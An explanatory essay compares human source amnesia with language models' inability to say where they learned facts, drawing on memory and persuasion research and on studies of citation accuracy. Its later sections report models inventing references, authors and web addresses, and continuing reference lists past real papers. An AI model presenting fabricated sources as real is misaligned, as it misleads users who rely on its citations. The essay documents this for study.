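# Source amnesia in people and language models: what is lost when knowledge outlives its source

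## What is source amnesia, and what is lost when a model learns from text?

Source amnesia is knowing something without being able to say where, when or from whom one learned it. Psychologists have studied it in hypnotised subjects and in patients with damaged memories, but a mild form is common. Most adults know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but few could name the lesson or book that taught them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, similarly learn a vast number of facts from text but usually cannot identify the texts. This loss does little harm unless one of the sources turns out to be bad.

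Suppose a doctor reads in a medical journal that a compound protects the kidneys. The journal is reputable and the trial looks careful, so she believes it. She prescribes the compound for years, teaches her students to do the same, and eventually forgets where she read about it. Then the editors retract the article. She may see the notice, but she does not connect it with anything she believes. Before the retraction, an AI company had also finished training a language model on text that included the article. When a user asks about the compound, the model answers that it protects the kidneys. Nothing in the answer shows that the claim came from the article, and the retraction does not change the model.

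Real doctors have come close to this. *Mistakes in Scientific Studies Surge* (2011), Gautam Naik's report for the *Wall Street Journal*, traces the history of a trial called COOPERATE. In 2003 the researcher Naoyuki Nakao reported in *The Lancet* that two common blood-pressure drugs worked far better together than alone against a sign of kidney disease. The paper made the combination popular, and by 2008 about 140,000 patients in the United States were taking it. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in October 2009, but nearly two years later tens of thousands of patients were still on the treatment. We can't tell from these figures what their doctors remembered. Some may never have heard of the retraction, and in rare cases the combination did help.

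### Facts and the occasions of learning them

The usual terms for what the doctor has kept and lost come from the psychologist Endel Tulving, who in 1972 divided memory into two kinds. Episodic memory holds events from a person's own past, each with its time and place. Semantic memory holds facts, concepts and the meanings of words. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* gives the example of a person who remembers that she was born in a hospital but doesn't remember being born there. The doctor's memory of reading the journal one afternoon is episodic, and her knowledge that the compound protects the kidneys is semantic. She has source amnesia when she still knows the fact but no longer remembers reading it.

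On Tulving's original account, this is not a malfunction. Renoult and Rugg explain in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that he thought semantic memory contains no record of how its contents got there. He also thought that semantic and episodic memory overlap and constantly interact. *Context Size and Set Size Effects*, a study of how people search their long-term memory, gives the example of someone who has just learned that the German for "dog" is "Hund". That person may produce the word by knowing it, by recalling the moment of learning it, or by some mix of the two. The doctor might still retrieve the claim by picturing the page a week after reading the article, but probably not ten years later.

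In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes later she could give some of its details, but she denied that anyone had read her a story and said the idea had merely passed through her mind. Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan discussed this case in *Retrieval without Recollection* (1984) and adopted the term "source amnesia", which they credited to a 1966 paper by Evans and Thorn. They used the term only when a person forgets the learning episode altogether and attributes the knowledge to a guess or a newspaper. When a person remembers learning a fact in the laboratory but names the wrong experimenter, they called it source forgetting.

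By that standard, a doctor who says a finding came from "some trial, I forget which journal" has source forgetting, and one who thinks she has always known the finding has source amnesia. The broader use of the term covers both and is more useful for discussing retractions, because either doctor could read the retraction notice and not recognise the article as the one she learned the finding from.

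### What a retraction takes away

The doctor can no longer supply the claim's provenance. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to judge its quality or trustworthiness. The record for her claim would run from the patients and the team that measured them, through the statistician and the journal's referees, to the printed page. If she had heard the claim from a colleague who had read the article, the record would also include the colleague.

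She accepted the claim without measuring a kidney herself. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for learning from what other people say or write. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from testimony, and so does most of the text a language model is trained on.

Testimony can justify a belief, which means making it reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a justified belief as one strongly connected to the aim of believing truly, for example through evidence or a sound way of forming beliefs. Most philosophers would grant that the doctor was justified when she read the article, even if the trial behind it later proved worthless, because the journal was respectable and she had no reason for suspicion.

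A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the evidence's support for the belief without giving a reason to think the belief is false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red on the assembly line, and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

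For the doctor, a rebutting defeater would be a large new trial in which patients on the compound lost kidney function faster than the others. The retraction is an undercutting defeater. Journals retract an article when its content is so flawed that its findings "cannot be relied upon", according to the *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). A retraction therefore concerns the article's worth as evidence, and the compound might still protect the kidneys.

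Not every retraction undercuts the evidence in an article. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists plagiarism, duplicate publication and copyright infringement among the grounds for retraction. A trial that was published twice may still be sound. So a doctor who learns only that an article was retracted needs to find out why before she can know how much support she has lost.

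COOPERATE faced defeaters of both types. The hospital that investigated it could not find any patient whose records matched the paper, which undermines the evidence, although Nakao insisted that he had fabricated nothing. The ON-TARGET trial, which ran from 2001 to 2007, tested a different pair of drugs from the same two classes. Health Imaging reported in *Lancet: Dual angiotensin blockade may harm kidneys* that the combination worsened major kidney outcomes in people at high risk of vascular disease. This counts against the claim itself, but not conclusively, because those patients had heart disease or diabetes and Nakao's paper concerned kidney patients without diabetes.

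McGrath's *Undercutting Defeat* treats forgetting and defeat as separate ways to lose a justification. In defeat, the original ground is still there but no longer supports the belief. The doctor had forgotten her ground before the retraction came, so it is unclear what was left for the retraction to defeat.

### A claim in the weights and a claim on the page

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. The procedure yields a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, sets out how the weights get their values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program runs through an enormous collection of text and compares the model's predictions with what the text actually contains. The penalty at each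 step is

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

and the program nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty on average. Suppose the text reads "the compound protects the kidneys" and the model gives "kidneys" a probability of 0.02 after the first four words. The loss, in natural logarithms, is about 3.9. If later adjustments bring the probability up to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7, and the model has become more likely to complete the sentence the way the article did. Nothing in the formula refers to who wrote the sentence, except where the preceding text happens to name the writer.

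Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as example answers to questions. Lin points out that fine-tuning changes the same weights that carry the model's knowledge, though people sometimes picture it as a filter laid over the pretrained model. Once training ends, ordinary conversation does not change the weights.

A model's context consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, including what the user has just typed, and any documents that the software has added. The model computes its answer from the context and its weights. Lin calls the information in the weights parametric memory, a lossy and biased compression of the training text. Lin distinguishes it from contextual memory and from external stores such as databases, whose contents are outside the model until software copies them into the context.

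A claim about the doctor's compound can therefore reach an answer by two routes. If someone pastes the article into the context, the title, journal, date and any "retracted" banner are all present as text, and each can influence the answer. If the claim comes from the weights, it isn't stored in a line or cell with a label attached. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms in language models, describes memory held inside the model as often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory held outside it.

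Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that models need an episodic memory, set human and machine memory side by side. Some of their ratings are these:

| | Lasts long term | Open to explicit reasoning | Learned from one exposure | Specific to one instance | Keeps when, where and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human episodic memory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Human semantic memory | yes | yes | no | no | no |
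| Text in a model's context | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weights after efficient fine-tuning | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The rows for semantic memory and fine-tuned weights are the same. The entries are judgements from a position paper, not measurements, and the last row covers methods of updating a model, not pretraining. Still, they capture the resemblance well, since a trained model is like a person who has facts but no memories of episodes. The doctor once had such a memory and lost it, but a model in training probably never has anything comparable to lose.

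Text in a model's context keeps its source only while it remains there, and even then models do not track it perfectly. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on the sources of items in a conversation. Accuracy was close to the maximum in single trials, but the pattern changed after a delay. External stores last longer. According to the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025), they allow precise tracking of provenance but slow down answers and return some irrelevant material. They help only if somebody recorded the source, and Pink and colleagues note that simple versions cut documents into chunks with little information about the original.

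*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) brought the comparison with human amnesia into the literature on hallucination, the production of false statements by models. In the paper's example, when asked to cite a source for an answer, Meta's LLaMA-2 made up an article and a summary of it, whereas Claparède's patient offered no source in the same position.

### Reporting, justification and revision

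Three questions arise about the doctor and the model, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

The doctor can report the source of a claim if she remembers it, while the model does so only if its output identifies a document that taught it the claim. A reference to a real document is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the model may have picked up the reference from the bibliographies of other papers. Similarly, the doctor could find the article by searching a database without remembering that she had once read it.

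The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* uses "the problem of forgotten evidence" for the question of whether a person's belief is still justified after they forget its source. One answer, preservationism, is that a belief justified at the start stays justified, other things equal, while memory retains it. Remembering the source doesn't by itself justify a belief. For example, a doctor may remember that a claim came from the manufacturer's brochure and still have little reason to believe it. Justification is ordinarily a property of beliefs, and Lin would reserve the word "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. For models, it is therefore safer to ask whether anything makes the claims they state reasonable to rely on.

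Whether a learner can revise a claim depends heavily on what undermines it. A new trial with the opposite result is about the compound, so the doctor can see the conflict without remembering where her belief came from. A retraction notice is about an article, and she no longer remembers that her belief came from it. She can act on the notice only if it also describes the finding and she recognises it as something she believes. With a model, a user can paste the notice into the context and may get a corrected answer. This does not change the weights, so the model may well tell the next user, whose context does not include the notice, that the compound protects the kidneys.

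## What happens to people's beliefs when they forget the source?

The doctor in the example forgot her source over years, which is too slow to observe in a laboratory, but patients with severe memory disorders can forget a source in minutes. Schacter and colleagues describe an early case, a young man with a head injury whom Schacter, Tulving and Wang tested in 1981. They asked him trivia questions, such as who holds the world record for shaking hands (Theodore Roosevelt), and told him the answers. Twenty minutes later he recalled or recognised more than half of the answers, but he remembered how he had learned them only 11 per cent of the time. Usually he thought he had guessed, or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine. A matched control subject remembered the source of every correct answer.

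Healthy people also forget sources faster than content. In 1977 Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill showed students photographs of faces in two different rooms. Two days later the students recognised 96 per cent of the faces but chose the right room only 58 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. This isn't source amnesia in the strict sense, because the students had to pick a room and couldn't say that they didn't remember seeing the face in the experiment at all.

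### Invented facts from two experimenters

For their 1984 experiments, Schacter and colleagues made up facts that people could only have learned in the laboratory. Two experimenters sat at opposite ends of a table. One would ask, for example, what job Bob Hope's father had, and then give the answer, "fireman". If a patient guessed an invented answer before hearing it, the experimenter called it wrong and substituted another. The experimenters also mixed in questions with well-known answers, such as what Al Capone did, so that "school" or "television" would be a sensible reply when they asked patients where they had learned something.

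The eight patients had memory disorders from causes including early Alzheimer's disease, encephalitis and head injury. Each question was repeated after one or four others, at about half a minute per question. Healthy people in a pilot study got over 90 per cent of the facts and sources right. The patients recalled 30 per cent of the facts, and for 39 per cent of those they did not remember that either experimenter had told them. One patient correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats but said she had got this from a newspaper article. More often, patients said they had guessed or worked out the answer.

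These patients had very poor memories in general, and perhaps anyone whose memory of an event is weak enough will lose the source in the same way. To find out, Schacter and colleagues read 54 invented facts to 24 students and tested half of them after twenty minutes and half after a week. A week was long enough to bring the students' recall down to the patients' level, but their errors about the source were different:

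| | Patients, within minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| Of those, credited to the right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Credited to the wrong experimenter (source forgetting) | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Credited to neither experimenter (source amnesia) | 39% | 3% | 6% |

After a week, the students often mixed up the two experimenters, but they nearly always knew that one of the two had told them the fact. Weak memory alone therefore doesn't explain what happened to the patients. The comparison is rough, because there were only eight patients and their test was different and much easier.

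Schacter and colleagues suspected that damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, contributes to source amnesia. Patients who did worse on two tests sensitive to such damage also showed more source amnesia, with a correlation of 0.74. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. They then tested four patients who had signs of frontal damage without a severe memory disorder, and none showed source amnesia. If frontal damage contributes, it seems to do so only together with severe memory loss.

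A week is much shorter than the doctor's ten years, and Schacter and colleagues accept that after months or years, healthy people might show as much source amnesia as the patients. Their results suggest that the doctor would have confused one journal with another long before she forgot having read about the compound.

Age also affects memory for sources. Schacter (1991) started from the two-experimenter method to study older adults. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) describe evidence that older adults have trouble remembering sources, and they raise the possibility that ageing harms memory for sources more than other kinds of memory. Older people may also remember fewer facts. As in comparisons of patients with students, researchers therefore have to show that the loss of sources is larger than the general decline in memory would predict.

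### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, give the most influential account of memory for sources. They argue that memories generally have no source labels, so people have to infer where a memory came from. On this account, the students would have to infer whether a memory came from experimenter A or experimenter B. The encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring* gives everyday examples, such as deciding whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it.

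On this account, an experience leaves traces of what the person saw and heard, where and when it happened, how they felt and what they were thinking. Some of these traces come back when the person later remembers the experience. To judge the source, the person compares them with what memories from different sources are usually like. Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and surroundings than memories of imagined events, which tend to include more of the thinking that produced them. Most of these judgements are quick, and people don't notice making them. When more is at stake, they may reason more slowly and ask whether a source is plausible. For example, someone may realise that she can't have heard a story from Anna because she hadn't met Anna yet.

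Suppose the doctor remembers a graph with two diverging lines on a page of small print. She will probably conclude, correctly, that she read about the compound in a journal. Ten years later, she has forgotten the graph and remembers only the claim. If someone asks where she learned it, she may reason that claims like this usually come from large trials in good journals, and name one. This may feel like remembering to her, but her answer is based more on her idea of medical publishing than on the article. If the claim had instead come from a drug company's brochure, the same reasoning would lead her to credit it to a more reliable source.

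Source monitoring predicts that people will remember sources better when the sources are easier to tell apart, even if they remember the content no better. Two experiments that Schacter and colleagues review fit this prediction. Rothkopf, Fisher and Billington had people watch three speakers make statements, either on one television monitor or on three. People who watched three monitors remembered the statements no better, but they were considerably better at remembering who had made them. Geiselman and Crawley told some listeners about the speakers' personal histories beforehand. Those listeners recognised no more sentences than the others did, but they were better at saying which speaker had read each one.

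The account also explains why some mistakes are more common than others. People confuse sources that resemble each other, such as two experimenters at the same table. They may take a vivid dream or fantasy for a real event because it left the kind of detail that real events leave. They may also come to believe something from a novel or a tabloid after forgetting where they read it. Johnson and colleagues discuss this along with cryptomnesia, in which a person remembers someone else's idea and takes it for a new idea of their own. A scientist who proposes an experiment that a colleague suggested last year may sincerely think it is hers, because she remembers the idea but not hearing it. Claparède's patient made much the same mistake about the story he had read to her.

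Even a correct answer about a source may be a guess. A doctor who names the right journal may remember reading the article, or she may know which journal usually publishes trials of that kind.

### Distrusted messages that gain influence

When people forget a source, they can also forget a reason to doubt what it said. During the Second World War, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield measured the opinions of American soldiers either five days or nine weeks after showing them an army propaganda film. The film had a larger effect after nine weeks, and the researchers called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. They suggested that the soldiers discounted the film at first because they distrusted its makers, but later remembered its message and forgot who made it.

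Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this explanation on students at Yale. Each student read four short articles that ended with the name of a supposed author or publication, and the researchers varied the names. An article about whether shops should keep selling antihistamines without a prescription was attributed either to the "New England Journal of Biology and Medicine", which 95 per cent of the students trusted, or to a popular picture magazine, which 6 per cent trusted. An article about nuclear submarines was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*.

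The source made little difference to how much the students learned. They answered 84 per cent of factual questions correctly after reading articles from trusted sources and 82 per cent after articles from distrusted ones. But the source did affect their opinions. Hovland and Weiss counted the cases in which a student moved towards the article's position and subtracted those in which a student moved away. Immediately after reading, this net shift was 23 per cent of cases for trusted sources and 7 per cent for distrusted ones. Four weeks later it had fallen by about 11 points for trusted sources and risen by about 7 for distrusted ones, which left the two almost level.

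However, many of the students had not forgotten the source. Among those who read an article from a distrusted source and did not already agree with it, 93 per cent could name the source immediately and 55 per cent could still do so four weeks later. Hovland and Weiss concluded that the sleeper effect may not require forgetting. It may be enough that a student no longer thinks of *Pravda* when asked about submarines, even though she could name it as the source if asked. If so, reminding people of the source should undo the effect. When Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953, people again gave the distrusted speaker's message less weight than the trusted speaker's.

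Later researchers had so much trouble reproducing the sleeper effect that by the 1970s some recommended giving up on it. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, combined 72 sets of data from 24 reports. They measured changes of opinion in standard deviations so that they could compare studies with different scales. On average, people who had been given a reason to distrust a message moved towards it by 0.08 over time. But people who had seen no message moved by the same amount, so the average shows no real gain. People who had received a message from a trusted source moved away from it by 0.21 over the same period. Distrusted messages therefore usually keep their influence rather than gain more, while trusted messages lose some of theirs.

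A real gain of about 0.25 appeared when the reason for distrust came after the message and readers were willing and able to think about the arguments. Kumkale and Albarracín explain that these readers find the arguments convincing before they learn not to rely on them. The warning holds their opinions back for a while, but its influence fades faster than that of the arguments. The effect was also larger in studies with a disclaimer telling readers that the message was wrong (0.22) than in studies with only an untrustworthy source (0.02). Timing may explain part of this difference, because the disclaimers always came after the message.

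This result is worrying for retractions, which also come after the message and tell readers not to rely on it. A doctor might read the notice, recognise the finding and stop prescribing the compound. Months later she may still remember the arguments for it, which she has explained to students many times, but no longer think of the notice, which she read once. The experiments did not test doctors or retractions, though, and the effect was fairly small even under good conditions.

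The evidence that forgetting causes the sleeper effect is suggestive but limited. Only 11 of the data sets recorded how many people still remembered the reason for distrust, and across those, the effect was larger where fewer people remembered it. In some of the experiments that Gruder and colleagues published in 1978, no more than 6 per cent of people remembered the reason. The length of the delay made no clear difference to the effect, possibly because people forget the arguments as well as the warning.

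### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People can also keep a belief when they remember that its source was worthless. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 204 female high school and undergraduate students. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their social sensitivity. The experimenters told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, and later explained that they had decided these results in advance and at random. The participants understood and accepted this, but those who had "succeeded" still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those who had "failed". People who had watched both the test and the explanation made similar judgements about the participants.

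Psychologists call this belief perseverance. Most people care whether they are perceptive, and the effect might depend on that kind of personal stake. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) therefore studied beliefs about whether people who take risks make better firefighters, a question their 70 Stanford students were unlikely to care about. Some students read about a successful firefighter who preferred risky choices and an unsuccessful one who preferred cautious ones. Others read about a pair with the opposite pattern. All of these students then wrote a page explaining the pattern they had seen. Most of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence, had given other students the opposite evidence, and did not know the truth themselves.

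Afterwards the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option. Among those who still believed the evidence, students who had seen the bold hero expected successful firefighters to choose it 52 percentage points more often than unsuccessful ones, while students who had seen the cautious hero expected them to choose it 14 points less often. Among those who had learned that the evidence was invented, the figures were 36 points more often and 1 point less often. The gap between the bold-hero and cautious-hero groups shrank from 66 points to 37, so more than half of it remained.

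Only a few minutes had passed, and the students knew that the case studies were invented, so forgetting the source can't explain the result. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the students' own explanations were responsible. A student who had seen the bold hero might have written that firefighters must act quickly and accept danger. That argument doesn't mention the two invented men and sounds reasonable without them. Anderson and colleagues compare this student to a scientist who has explained why early humans would have settled in the region where some fossils were found. If the fossils turn out to be worthless as evidence, the explanation still makes the settlement seem likely.

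In a sense, the student may still have lost track of a source. She knows where she read about the firefighters, but she may not realise how much they shaped her own argument. If she had seen the other pair, she might have argued just as convincingly that good firefighters are careful. Anderson and colleagues think a belief should return to where it started when all the evidence for it proves worthless, but the philosopher Gilbert Harman has argued that keeping such a belief can be reasonable.

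People can be helped to drop a false impression by learning that such impressions can survive the loss of their evidence. In the 1975 experiments, Ross and colleagues told some participants only that their results were false, which was not enough to remove their mistaken views of their own ability. A fuller debriefing, which explained how false impressions survive, generally did remove them.

### Corrections that people remember but do not fully use

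Beliefs about a single event can also survive a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. According to an early report, a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later report corrected this, stating that the closet was empty. Readers then answered questions such as why the fire produced so much smoke. Many still mentioned the paint or the gas, and did so more often than readers whose version never included them. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

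In the 1994 experiments, readers who received a correction immediately relied on the false information as often as those who received it later. This is evidence against the explanation that readers keep relying on false information only because they don't revise all the conclusions they drew before the correction, such as that the paint caused the smoke. Johnson and Seifert, in *Memory and Discredited Information*, call this failure an editing problem. If it were the whole explanation, an immediate correction should have worked better, because readers would have drawn fewer conclusions by then.

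The false information seems to survive because it explains something. In another conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that readers kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the same content was mentioned only in passing. A reader who stops believing that the closet held paint and gas no longer knows why there was so much smoke, and learning that the closet was empty doesn't explain it. Johnson and Seifert found that a replacement cause, such as evidence of arson, reduced the effect.

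In later experiments of this kind, a correction typically cuts mentions of the false information by half at best. People who believe the correction rely on the false information less, but it still has a substantial effect even when they rate the correction as highly credible. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that this can happen even when people remember the correction well. In that study, participants who were warned in detail about this continued influence before they started relied less on the outdated information, but still used it to some extent.

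Retraction notices often leave the same kind of gap. Suppose the doctor's patients have done well on the compound, and she has always credited it. A notice that the article is unreliable takes away a reason for her belief but doesn't explain why her patients are well. She may remember the notice and still think of the compound whenever she wonders about their good health. A notice might change her mind more effectively if it gave a better explanation, such as other treatment the patients were receiving.

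The doctor could therefore keep prescribing for different reasons. If she no longer thinks of the retraction when she writes a prescription, a reminder on her screen should help. If she remembers it but still finds her old explanation convincing, a reminder will help much less, and she needs a better explanation. Researchers can similarly test a language model with and without the retraction notice in its context.

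## Can a language model say where it learned a fact?

A user who asks a chatbot where it learned that the compound protects the kidneys will often get a reference with authors, journal and year. The paper may exist and may even report the finding. But ordinary training doesn't record which documents a model learned each claim from. Unless the model can search, it has to produce a reference the way it produces any other sentence, by predicting likely text.

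### How training mixes documents together

The penalty in pretraining, −log p(next token | preceding tokens), is one number for each prediction. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which shows how the average penalty would change if each weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If it stays the same over T steps, the result is

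final weights = starting weights − η × (gradient 1 + gradient 2 + … + gradient T)

Suppose the doctor's article raised one weight by 0.003, a textbook raised it by 0.004 and a blog post lowered it by 0.002. The program keeps only the total, an increase of 0.005, which many other combinations of texts could also have produced.

Real training mixes documents even more thoroughly. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used batches of up to 2,048 text sequences, so each gradient was an average over many texts. Their program also carried part of each gradient over into later steps, and that part took about 50 steps to shrink to half a per cent of its original size.

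A document's contribution also depends on what the model has already learned. The push on the model's score for the word "kidneys" is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If the article comes early in training, p may be 0.02. If it comes after dozens of reviews that make the same claim, p may be 0.95, and the push is about one-twentieth as large. The same article could therefore teach a model the claim in one training run and add almost nothing in another.

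Chang and colleagues watched facts build up in OLMo, an open model whose developers have released its training data and intermediate versions. They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training text. They then measured how probable the model found each fact after every step. The probability jumped when the model trained on a passage and fell again as training moved on to other text. To measure how much of the gain lasted, they used

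share retained = (log p now − log p before the first exposure) / (log p at its peak − log p before the first exposure)

A value of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it. In these experiments, Chang and colleagues found that a model learns a fact through many small gains, each followed by some forgetting. A model can therefore retain a claim that keeps appearing in new texts, but may forget the title of an article that made the claim if it sees that title only a few times.

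Varied wording, as well as repetition, helps a model answer questions about a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. When each person had one biography in a fixed format, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions about it correctly, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. Their accuracy rose sharply when the biographies came in several wordings and sentence orders. Training on many biographies of some people also helped the models answer questions about people who had only one, so a single article may sometimes be enough for a model to learn a fact it can state on request. Still, the facts a model can state will tend to be those that appeared in its training data in several forms.

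Losing this detail helps make the knowledge useful. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge as stored information "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered", and contrasts it with memorising a particular sentence. By that definition, a model that can state the claim only in the article's words has memorised a text without learning the fact.

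### Sources that survive training

The name of a source is also text, and a model learns it when the name helps to predict other text. If hundreds of reviews cite the same author and year after the claim about the compound, predicting that citation lowers the loss, so training strengthens the link between the claim and the citation, just as it does between the compound and the kidneys.

Language models recall references to famous papers more accurately. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer science and found that it reproduced references almost word for word once a paper had about 1,000 citations. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), titles and first authors were more accurate for papers with more citations (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50), but years were not (0.04). The model seemed to guess the year from the period when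 research on the topic was most active.

Models can also learn labels that researchers put in the text. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented diaries in which every entry began with the diarist's name and a number, then asked them to reproduce all of one person's entries in order. Large enough models learned to give the right number of entries with the right content, although they did better when all of a person's entries were in one document. Developers can add source labels to training text, but ordinary web text has them only by chance.

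Even when the training text includes the label, it may be in the wrong place. A journal article usually gives its title and authors before its findings, so training on the article mostly rewards predicting the finding from the title. A user who asks for the source needs the model to produce the title from the finding. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) reports that models find reversed questions of this kind harder. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Models were no worse at reversed questions when they could pick the answer from a list. A model might similarly recognise the doctor's article among four titles without being able to name it.

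A language model can retain a trace of when it learned a fact, even if nothing in the text labels it. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on six sets of facts about people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so that nothing from pretraining could help. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes while processing text. The probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After extra fine-tuning, the model answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time when asked which stage a name came from.

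The probe picks up recency. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an old set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, and training longer on a set moved it in the same direction. Thirty more rounds of training on all six sets shuffled together weakened the trace but did not erase it. The trace resembles a person's sense of having learned something lately, and it would not distinguish two articles that the model trained on at about the same time.

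### References from memory

When a model without search gives a source, it assembles one from what it has learned about the topic and about how references look. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such sources are real. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55 per cent gave a title that matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35 per cent.

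Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10 per cent of its responses, but it declined to give a reference in 52 per cent. Of the references it did give, 21 per cent were invented. Declining is often the right response to a question about a source, but only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did it at all often. No model got every detail right in more than 55 per cent of its responses.

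The mistakes models make when citing real papers show how they put references together. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, 97 per cent had the correct journal and 96 per cent the correct year, but only 52 per cent had the correct list of authors. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the others were made up. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also found that authors were the least accurate part of references in computer science. Models may get the first author right more often because writers tend to cite a paper by that author's name and leave the others to the reference list.

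The models gave the right year 96 per cent of the time, which is too accurate for guesses based only on topic, so they must have stored more about these papers than their topics. When the title was real but the identifier did not lead to the paper, the year was correct only 65 per cent of the time. Topaz and colleagues found one reference that combined the exact title of a heart study with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

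Other tests without search give a similarly wide range. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and found no good match for 11 to 57 per cent of the references, depending on the model. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work, as one would expect if models learn references through repetition. When at least three models named the same work, it was real about 96 per cent of the time. When questions did not ask for a citation, none of the models' 3,030 answers included a formal one.

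Language models seem to start inventing facts when they learn real ones. In experiments with biographies, Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as models learned facts about individuals, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in their training data. Similarly, a model that has learned what references to kidney trials look like can write a reference to a trial that never took place.

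A language model can also repeat one well-learned reference instead of citing others. When researchers asked ChatGPT-5.3 for sources on 15 topics in the treatment of open fractures, it gave the same review article for more than half of them. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that this review was one of only four articles the model cited without error. Counting each repeat made the model look more accurate than it was.

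These studies test only whether a reference is real, not whether the model learned anything from the paper. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, 50 of the 69 missing references were already fabricated in the published papers, so those passages had no real original reference to find.

### References with search

A model with search can copy titles and web addresses from its context. This should help, but the model can still write an address from memory or get one wrong. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten systems cited. Between 3 and 13 per cent of the addresses led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed.

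The rate was 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary search and 10.7 per cent for deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. There were only two such agents. Google's apparently invented 13.3 per cent of its addresses, and OpenAI's 3.5 per cent. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1 per cent. These rates are not directly comparable with those for models without search, because they count web addresses rather than whole references.

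Tests of finished products show fewer invented references than most tests of models working from memory. According to *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 7 per cent of the 2,736 references it gave in answers about orthopaedic guidelines, but fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* found no invented references in cardiology when the tools listed up to ten papers. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh place and nine on one new and broad topic. It seems to have continued the list after running out of real papers.

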